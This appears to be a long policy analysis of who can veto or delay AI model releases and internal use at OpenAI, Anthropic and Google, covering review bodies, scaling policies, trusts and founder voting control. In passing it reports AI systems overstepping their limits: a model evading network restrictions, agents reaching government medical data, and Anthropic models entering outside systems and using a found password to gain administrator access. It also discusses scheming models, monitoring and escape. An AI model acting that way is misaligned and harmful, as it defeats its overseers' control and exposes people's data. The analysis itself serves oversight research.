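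News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it. OpenAI dropped that version but kept the underlying base model for later ones, and Jain promised an investigation into the cause. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited several weeks longer than planned for a new Astra. If OpenAI fixed the two failings in that time, the delay achieved what supporters of short delays hope for. Results for both versions on the same tests would show whether it fixed them.

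### Who decided

Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designated should have made each of these decisions. The roles the SAG and the SSC played are unknown. In its posts of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and mentioned neither body. Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra without saying who made it. Associated Press (2026) attributed the delay to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers, which suggests that the objection came from staff but does not establish who made the final decision.

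OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes both bodies' roles in general terms. The SAG may review such determinations, and the SSC oversees them. The word "may" leaves open whether the SAG reviewed GPT-6.1 Astra. The two formal delays that Kolter described in court do not show whether it did, because he testified in May, before any of the Astra decisions.

At least three explanations fit the public facts. Jain's team may have found the problems and never put the model forward for release. The SAG may have advised against the launch and persuaded Altman. Or the SSC may have insisted on safeguards that OpenAI could not add by October. The first seems slightly more likely, because Jain described a general bar for safety and alignment and did not mention any of the framework's thresholds.

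The difference matters for the next dispute. If the decision depended on Jain's team, it could go the other way under a different head of safety systems, and the previous one had announced his departure only in July. If the SAG persuaded Altman, its advice influenced a launch decision, but he could reject it next time. Only the third case would involve a reviewer using a power that management could not simply ignore. OpenAI could say in one sentence which of the three happened, without revealing anything about the model.

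### Two frameworks for one company

OpenAI now has a second policy that covers much of the same ground. In May 2026 it published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The new document gives the SAG much less to do:

| Question | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
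|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | SAG determines | Names no body |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | SAG assesses and recommends; leadership decides | SAG's recommendations inform a written justification |
| Do the rules cover this model? | SAG decides doubtful cases | Names no body |
| Should the framework change? | SAG reviews proposals and makes a recommendation | SAG is one of several that may propose changes; the legal department oversees them |
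| What if a model reaches the top level for cyberattacks? | Development halts until a standard exists | No automatic halt; no release while the risk is unacceptable |
| Do the rules cover internal deployment? | Yes, for agents that substantially advance capability | Only "in some cases" |

The SAG also loses its duty to approve the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI must still present material changes to the SSC.

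These omissions matter because OpenAI has named the new document as its framework under SB 53, so it is the one California can enforce. If leadership launched a model without asking the SAG whether it had crossed a threshold, that would depart from the Preparedness Framework but perhaps not from the new one. The new document refers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on decision-making for "additional detail", and a prosecutor could argue that this makes the appendix binding. OpenAI would presumably answer that referring to the appendix does not commit the company to following it. Even if the prosecutor won, the appendix lets leadership decide without the SAG.

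Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one and doubts OpenAI's commitment to the parts left out. This is unfair in one respect, because the new framework is broader in places. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework also covers the manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. Legal caution may explain the gaps better than a loss of interest in safety. A company that faces penalties for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer, and a detailed role for an internal reviewer is easy to omit.

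### Models that never leave the building

The new framework's most serious gap is internal deployment. It covers a company's own use of its models only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model will get around human oversight. Much of the danger in 2026 arose before release. A power over releases did not help against the Hugging Face breach, or in September, when a model still in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions.

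The Preparedness Framework is better here, since it covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. For models with High cyber capability, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale" internal use. However, Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's monitors of its models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues had warned about this gap in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025). Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They argued that the most advanced models would exist first inside the companies that build them, and that companies would have growing reasons to keep them there. A model that can do AI research is very valuable to its developer, and selling access to it also helps competitors. If a model used inside the company secretly pursued its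 own goals, it could gain access to resources and influence the design of its successors.

Stix and colleagues proposed that each company create an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. These bodies would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review. Companies would test models for scheming before staff could use them, limit access to people who need it, and share the results with selected staff and government agencies. This would bring the review forward to when a model first gets access to the company's systems. Reviewers appointed by management could still be as easy to overrule as the SAG, so the board would need its own power to stop internal use.

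OpenAI has since adopted parts of this idea. Astra had to pass what OpenAI calls a "blocking alignment evaluation" before staff could use it. OpenAI did not say who could waive a failure. OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家.

Apollo is also one of the four organisations supplying OpenAI's embedded assessors, who will start with models in training and internal use. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. The assessors can therefore embarrass OpenAI, which is useful, but the published terms give them no power to stop a model.

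The gap will widen if companies release fewer of their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, and so few people cannot show how common these views are among thousands of staff. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

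Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If reviewers block a release and the company then uses the same model to run thousands of its own agents, the block protects the public from misuse by customers but not from the model escaping. A veto that covers only releases could increase that risk, because internal use would become the easiest way to benefit from a rejected model.

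### Should a company decide alone?

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should be making such decisions. Companies gain from having the best model on the market, and a competitor may launch while a careful company waits. OpenAI had also repeatedly failed to contain its models, and after its agents accessed Australian government medical data it seemingly took weeks to tell officials. Jackson wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees share part of this concern and told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

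Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Such an order would also cover internal deployment, which a government licence for releases would not.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump adviser on AI, opposed outside control. He said that companies should manage any safety risks themselves and that the warnings were "becoming a panic", CBS News reported. Other opponents feared that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. President Trump called worries about AI endangering humanity a "hoax", although his administration had held up models from two companies in June.

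Those June interventions support a more specific worry about a government veto, which is that a government approving customers one by one, without published criteria, could favour its allies or punish a company that has criticised it. The government may also want the most dangerous capabilities for its own armed forces and spies, a conflict of interest that differs from a company's but is not obviously smaller. If a company's reviewers block a model by mistake, the company can release it later, but a mistaken government order may need a court to undo it.

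How much a second decision-maker would add depends mainly on whether it does its own tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's reviewers miss 30 of every 100 unsafe models and a government's reviewers miss 40. If their mistakes are independent and both must approve a release, only 12 unsafe models get through. Requiring both approvals also delays more safe models. If the company's reviewers hold back 10 of every 100 and the government's hold back 20, together they hold back 28. But if the government only rereads the company's test results, it will miss mostly the same unsafe models, and nearly 30 could still get through.

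The British institute's results on Astra suggest that outside testers can find problems that a company's own tests miss. This is a good reason to give them early access and publish their findings before a launch, even if they have no power to stop it. A power to delay launches, with published criteria and a fixed deadline, would be a stronger check than early access and publication, and would give officials less room for favouritism than the customer-by-customer approval of June 2026. It would also help the SAG, because management would find it riskier to reject a recommendation that an outside reviewer might repeat a week later.

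## Anthropic's responsible officer, board and trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) shares the decision to release a model with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whereas OpenAI's SAG can only advise. Above them are the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board. Anthropic held back models or training several times in 2026. Its own management appears to have made each of these decisions except in June, when the government forced it to take two models offline. These decisions therefore provide little evidence about whether the RSO, the board or the trust could stop a release that Amodei wanted.

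### From risk report to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, bases decisions on a Risk Report. The report covers every model the public can use, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic publishes a new one every three to six months, in four steps:

1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write the report.
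2. Other staff criticise it, looking for gaps and weak methods. Trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. Amodei and the RSO read the report and the criticism. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release or development plans that follow from it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the staff criticism to the board and the LTBT.

An employee's objection should therefore reach the directors and trustees in writing, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2022 had to rely on Altman's summaries. At least 200 employees must receive the report without redactions, about 4% of the roughly 5,300 that thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites from the company's listing documents. Most other employees get a version with few redactions. Until July, every employee with regular clearance received the unredacted report, but Anthropic decided some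 of the material was too sensitive to share so widely.

Staff can also report a breach of the policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. The board is told about these complaints every quarter, or promptly if Anthropic confirms a breach involving a material safety risk. This process does not delay a release during an investigation.

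The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after Amodei and the RSO have made it, but both must approve the Risk Report first if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, Anthropic thinks that models like its own are dangerous but argues that launching another adds little risk because competitors already sell similar ones. This is the argument a company in a race would find most convenient, and either body can veto a release that relies heavily on it.

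The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a "major role". If Amodei and the RSO decide, they could avoid the vote by basing their case mainly on other reasons, much as a claimed exemption nearly kept GPT-4 Turbo from going before the DSB. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between two reports, it has to publish an analysis of the model's risks, but the policy doesn't require the board or the trust to approve the analysis.

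In other cases, a release seems to need approval only from Amodei and the RSO. The RSO's listed duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, so the RSO could in principle block such a decision by refusing. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two, and it doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or can dismiss them. If Amodei can replace the RSO at will, he could get around a refusal by appointing someone who would approve the release.

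Anthropic has given the job to co-founders. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, according to AI Productivity. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but also has more to lose from a delay. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 242 million shares for Kaplan, including some options. They were worth about $20 billion at the $83 offer price the Associated Press reported in November 2026. A delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost him $200 million on paper, or $40 million after allowing for the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity.

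Outside reviewers provide another check, though usually a late one. The LTBT can ask for an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. A model may already be on sale by then. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods of one Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

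Anthropic must get an external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information outsiders need to judge the risk. Any one of Amodei, the RSO, the board or the LTBT can decide that a report leaves out too much, so management cannot prevent the review by disagreeing. A model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. In a filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic indicated that it should treat this threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. The rule may therefore apply to the next report.

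### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The Responsible Scaling Officer gained authority early and kept it, but the commitment to pause weakened.

| Version | Commitment to pause | Authority of the RSO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Stop training stronger models if safeguards fall behind | Carries out the policy |
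| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Wider duties; decides with the chief executive |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Dropped, except in two scenarios involving competitors | Still decides with the chief executive; board and LTBT must approve some reports |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | As in 3.0, but Anthropic states that it remains free to pause | Unchanged |

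Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 after reviewing its first year, during which the company had broken some of its own rules. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that staff finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out what a model can do. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work, and stopped asking the board to approve the tests in advance. Although these changes loosened the rules, the revision also gave the RSO more power by expanding the role's duties, and it added internal criticism of the reports.

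In the first RSP, Anthropic had also promised to define each AI Safety Level (ASL) of safeguards before its models reached the level below. It dropped the promise in March 2025 because it added "unnecessary complexity". Two months later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked what a commitment means if a company can reverse it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and Anthropic later added that the current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered tests for warning signs, which the current policy lacked.

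About a week before that launch, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that someone trying to build a biological weapon was more likely to trick the public model into helping than to get a copy from one of the few employees able to steal it.

The largest change came in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains that under the earlier policy, Anthropic would stop training once a model reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. That policy was already somewhat flexible in practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to reduce the interim risk "to acceptable levels" if it could not put the full ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately.

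Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it saw a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic now commits to delay in only two scenarios. In one, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has to match their precautions. If competitors are close behind and careless, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause. It thinks this scenario is likely enough to prepare for, and the old promise would have been hardest to keep in it.

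Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on two forums where many AI safety researchers write. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, and that the text had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that readers had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

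Some readers were unconvinced. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies, and argued that the policy could have stated such a condition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that people had relied on the commitment when making important decisions. In a follow-up, thezvi counted the RSO, Amodei, the board and the LTBT as useful "veto points" in the new version, but concluded that the policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time.

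Karnofsky is right that Anthropic broke no rule by revising its policy. Dropping the promise in advance was also more honest than breaking it at the last moment, since Anthropic maintains that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. But the critics have the better argument about the promise's value. A commitment to pause is useful mainly when a company would rather not pause, and Anthropic dropped its commitment less than nine months before it told investors to treat the threshold for automated research as met.

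Anthropic's other revisions have a similar weakness. Each had a plausible reason, but several came just before or after the old rule would have been inconvenient. The RSO is badly placed to prevent this, because the RSO and the chief executive are the two people who propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the LTBT, which has no vote.

The February rewrite also made it harder for the RSO to refuse a release, though it didn't change the RSO's formal authority. Under the old policy, an RSO who objected could point to a safeguard that the rules required and the model lacked. Under the new policy, the decision depends on whether the benefits justify the risks and whether the argument for safety is strong enough, and Amodei can reasonably disagree with the RSO about either.

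### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give some power over the company to people who would not profit from it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the company's outside lawyers, explains that the trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect a growing number of directors. At the end of 2023 they elected one of five directors, and they can now elect and remove a majority of the board.

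The trust does not decide releases itself, apart from its vote on marginal risk. It also cannot dismiss Amodei, as a spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports the same from the 2026 listing documents. If the trustees read a Risk Report on Monday and think Thursday's launch is dangerous, they can ask the directors they elected to order a delay. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them, and the new directors can order a delay or dismiss Amodei. That would be hard to finish by Thursday, so the trust is better suited to changing, over a year, how the company makes decisions than to stopping one model.

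Anthropic's structure could also fail for the same reasons OpenAI's board did in 2023. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that a similar crisis could happen there, although the structure seemed likely to be more stable. Amodei and the other founders are probably at least as important to Anthropic's staff as Altman was to OpenAI's, and a director appointed by a little-known trust might struggle to persuade the staff.

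The trustees are more independent than anyone else in the process. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that insulate them from any financial interest in the company, and Fortune reported in October 2026 that they may not directly hold its stock. The word "directly" could allow holdings through a fund, but their position is still very different from that of an RSO with $20 billion in shares.

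A lack of expertise may be a bigger problem. The trust is supposed to have five members with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC, was an early trustee. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and thezvi calls the LTBT a good governance body but not an AI safety body. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, and the RSP gives their committee no role of its own.

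### The founders' share

Anthropic's listing documents, filed publicly in October 2026, describe a second centre of control. The seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. The founders still at Anthropic decide by majority, with one vote each, how to use that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four people can therefore outvote all other shareholders on these matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

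This protects a decision to delay a model, because investors angry about the delay cannot vote the management out, but it protects a decision to launch equally well. OpenAI's SSC may not have the same protection from investors once OpenAI lists its shares. Anthropic's founders also have some influence over the choice of directors. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee.

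Critics have long asked whether the founders or investors could abolish the trust. A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or change it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the company's charter and concluded that Anthropic could not take away the trust's power as long as the Class T stock existed.

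The charter did allow amendments, though. According to Longterm Wiki, from November 2025 a change to the trust needed the support of either 75% of the founders' voting stock or 85% of all votes. The founders' holdings are nearly equal, so six of the seven would have had to agree under the first option.

According to thezvi's reading of the structure in the listing documents, the founders can overrule the LTBT if the employees side with them. Employees get their votes through another special class of stock, Class E, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity. A formal vote would be more orderly than OpenAI employees' mass threat to leave in 2023, and would give the trustees a chance to make their case. But it also lets the people the trust is supposed to check remove that check if enough of them agree.

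### When Anthropic held back

None of this machinery has visibly produced a refusal. The four main decisions to hold back in 2026 look like this:

| Decision | Main reason | Who decided | Imposed on management? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: only selected partners get Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking skills | Anthropic's management | No sign of it |
| September: pause in some training | Claude's unauthorised actions | Anthropic's management | No, though a staff letter may have helped |
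| Pretraining delayed by over a month, disclosed in October | Theft of model weights | Anthropic's management | No sign of it |
| 30 November: next pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | Security and alignment | Amodei announced it | No sign of it |

The RSP probably did not require the restriction on Mythos. None of the four capability thresholds in the July policy concerns cyberattacks, and the changelog does not show that one has been removed since April. In a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, Amodei listed "delaying Mythos" among the choices that had cost Anthropic money. thezvi agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

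In September, Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job. This kind of conditional approval is useful because a manager who wants the engineers back quickly has to finish the security work first.

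Staff may have influenced the September pause. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI as a direct result of the letter. But Amodei and Kaplan had also signed it, so the staff were asking for something their leaders already supported.

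The October filing disclosed that Anthropic had delayed a new base model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that four of Anthropic's models got into outside computer systems because a testing partner had left them connected to the internet. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access, and then accessed somebody's personal data.

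On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had raised its standards for starting training and was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its standards, and limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued.

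He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances its capabilities before using it to help build more powerful successors. This changes the default for internal deployment, because the delay applies even if nobody objects. Researchers get time to find problems without having to persuade anyone to stop. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require for such work, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

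### Are committed leaders enough?

The 2026 decisions are good evidence for the view that a company with committed leaders doesn't need an internal veto. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on AI developers' choices, and that a careful company can draw its competitors into a "Race to the Top". Anthropic's leaders have at times done more than they promised. thezvi read the October filing to mean that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, and 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next model.

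Committed leaders can also act earlier than most veto holders. Amodei's November decisions covered training and internal use as well as releases, and he did not have to persuade a committee that the first two were within its remit.

But management wanted all of these delays, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if the RSO objected to a launch that Amodei thought essential. The delays were also tolerable. Losing six weeks is a real setback when, by Amodei's estimate, only a few months often separate the leading American companies, but it probably doesn't decide who wins.

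Commitment to safety can also lead someone to favor a release. Calvin's list of complaints, to which Amodei replied, included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Someone who believes this can sincerely conclude that launching is the safest choice. According to thezvi, the filing also describes using AI to build better AI as central to the business, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A leader who holds both beliefs can argue for a launch on safety grounds whenever a competitor is close.

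Sincere leaders can also be wrong. Calvin also complained about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' intrusions were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back. Companies naturally interpret their own accidents charitably, and a reviewer with a veto would be useful for catching this kind of mistake even if everyone's motives were perfect.

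A check that depends on current leaders can still constrain them. Amodei could not quietly abandon his caution, because hundreds of employees read the full Risk Reports, the trustees receive the staff's criticism, and outside reviewers can publish their disagreement. To overrule the trust, he would need other founders and many employees to side with him in a formal vote. These obstacles would make a reckless launch slower and more embarrassing, but they would be less useful against a launch that the founders and most of the staff sincerely supported. The seven founders have worked together since at least 2021 and may well make the same mistakes as one another.

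The trust should matter more as the founders leave. Fortune reports that their special share loses its power once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The trustees would then no longer face a bloc with half the votes. The trust's own power has no end date, although shareholders can amend it. But nobody knows when the founders' share will lose its power, and Anthropic says AI is already speeding up its research.

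Amodei doesn't seem to think good leaders are enough for the industry. He wants independent testing and regulators who can block training, internal use or release when the risks are unacceptable, and these rules would bind Anthropic too. Without a new law, Anthropic could take a smaller step by writing into its Responsible Scaling Policy that it will hold a release if the Responsible Scaling Officer objects, and that nobody can dismiss the officer without the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent.

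## Safety reviewers at Google and Meta

Google, which makes Gemini, and Meta, which makes Llama, have staff who assess a model's risks, but neither company has clearly given them the power to block its release. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, names the officer who shares the release decision. In 2023, two Google reviewers advised against releasing a chatbot, and their manager reportedly removed that advice from their evaluation before senior leaders decided.

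### The Bard review

Google built Bard to compete with ChatGPT and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. That month, two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group wrote a risk evaluation recommending that the company block the release. They worried that Bard made dangerous or false statements and thought it was not ready despite its safeguards. The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that the group's director, Jen Gennai, changed the document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks, according to a summary by Business Insider India.

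Gennai gave a different account. She told Insider that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the resulting analysis to a committee of senior leaders from product, research and business. The committee approved a limited, experimental launch. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and that, because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed.

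Gennai could have both added risks to the list and removed the recommendation, so these accounts are partly compatible. Her view of the reviewers' role would explain why she thought a recommendation did not belong in the document. The accounts do conflict over whether she made the risks look less serious, which could be settled only by comparing the two versions of the document.

Bloomberg also reported on the evaluation, but said Gennai had overruled it. She answered that the decision was not hers alone and that senior leaders of other groups had taken part, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*. Bloomberg added that Google had told its AI ethics staff not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools. According to 9to5Google, a Google spokesperson replied that the company was still investing in its AI ethics teams.

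The most important question is whether the committee knew that two reviewers had advised against launching Bard. If it knew, it overrode them, as it was entitled to do. Otherwise, its members approved the launch without knowing of the objections, and the reviewers did not have even an adviser's influence.

### Who approves a Gemini model now

Google has since described a more formal system. Its *Progress Report* (February 2026) says that new models go to a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, and that products built on those models go through separate reviews. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes another body, the AGI Safety Council, and the laboratory's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version dated 17 April 2026) refers to an "appropriate governance function".

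| Body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not listed in Google's description | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior managers and members of Alphabet's board | Advises the board and management on long-term risks and opportunities |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind | Works on protection against extreme risks from future AI |
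| "Appropriate governance function" | Not named in the framework's section on governance | Must find the remaining risk acceptable before certain releases |

The forum and the governance function may well be the same body. If so, Google's default rule is stronger than OpenAI's, because Google has to wait for the forum's approval before releasing a model.

This approval amounts to a veto if safety staff sit on the forum and one of them can hold up a launch. If the forum consists mainly of the executives who built the model and want to ship it, its approval is simply management's decision. Google could show which is the case by publishing the forum's members and its rule for settling disagreements.

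Google's framework requires the governance function to act when a model reaches one of two types of capability level. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Tracked Capability Levels are lower and cover significant but less severe harm. Staff test a new model against these levels before its first release. If it reaches one, they add safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and submit the assessment to the governance function. For a critical level, they also have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

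A model that reaches none of the levels automatically counts as acceptable under the framework, so the people who interpret the tests decide whether this stage of review happens. Later versions of a model need a full assessment only if Google decides that they have meaningful new capabilities and that these could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about the same kind of decision.

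When Google's governance function reviews a model that people could misuse, it can consider how much risk the model adds beyond what competitors already sell. Anthropic can use the same marginal risk argument, but it requires special approval for a report that relies heavily on this argument. In Google's framework, it is one ordinary factor among several.

The framework is better on internal deployment. If a model reaches one of the levels for automating AI research or evading human control, the governance function must also approve "high-risk" internal uses. A reviewer could then object before Google's own staff gave the model access to important systems.

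The framework's governance section is a single paragraph. In it, Google says it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", which is almost exactly the phrase in the EU's Code of Practice, and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. The criticism seems fair, because an employee who wanted to object to a launch could not learn from that paragraph whom to tell or whether the launch would wait for an answer.

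Google also announced in August 2026 that the 90 members of its AI Responsibility team would leave DeepMind for Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and government relations. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks, and studies how chatbots affect their users. Google said it was moving the team to bring its safety and responsibility teams together and give them more influence. Some members feared losing access to DeepMind's developers and some of their independence, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), which cites Quartz. Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, replied that it would keep its work, headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds a concern that the team would become worse at detecting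 threats.

The move could help, because the team's managers will no longer work for the laboratory that wants to ship the model. But Global Affairs has its own reasons to care how a finding sounds. It is trying to persuade governments to regulate Google lightly, and a report that Gemini can help someone build a weapon would be awkward. Distance also makes it easier for developers to leave reviewers out of early conversations, even unintentionally. The team should be able to check King's promise of access fairly easily, since its members will notice if they start hearing about models later than they used to.

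### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. It initially limited access to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts to prevent misuse by hackers, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Attackers could use the model's skill at finding software flaws. Early testers had used Argon to find one in hospital software that exposed sensitive personal information and that other advanced models had missed.

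Google's tests supported this concern. According to the summary of its 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that Argon without safeguards was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. Nor could it rule out that the model was approaching the tracked level for evading human oversight.

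The framework requires the governance function's approval for models "reaching" a level, so on a strict reading, a model that might be "approaching" one does not yet need it. Google added safeguards anyway, so it seems to have treated the risk as real. But a reviewer who wanted to insist on formal approval would have had a stronger case under a requirement that applied whenever Google could not rule out that a model had reached a level.

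Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced the limited launch and wrote that such capabilities required "a phased approach". Press reports do not identify who made the decision. Under the process Google described in February, the Launch Review forum should have approved it. The US government may also have influenced it, since Google was giving officials early access through a voluntary process. The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon* suggests that Google wanted to avoid a standoff like Anthropic's.

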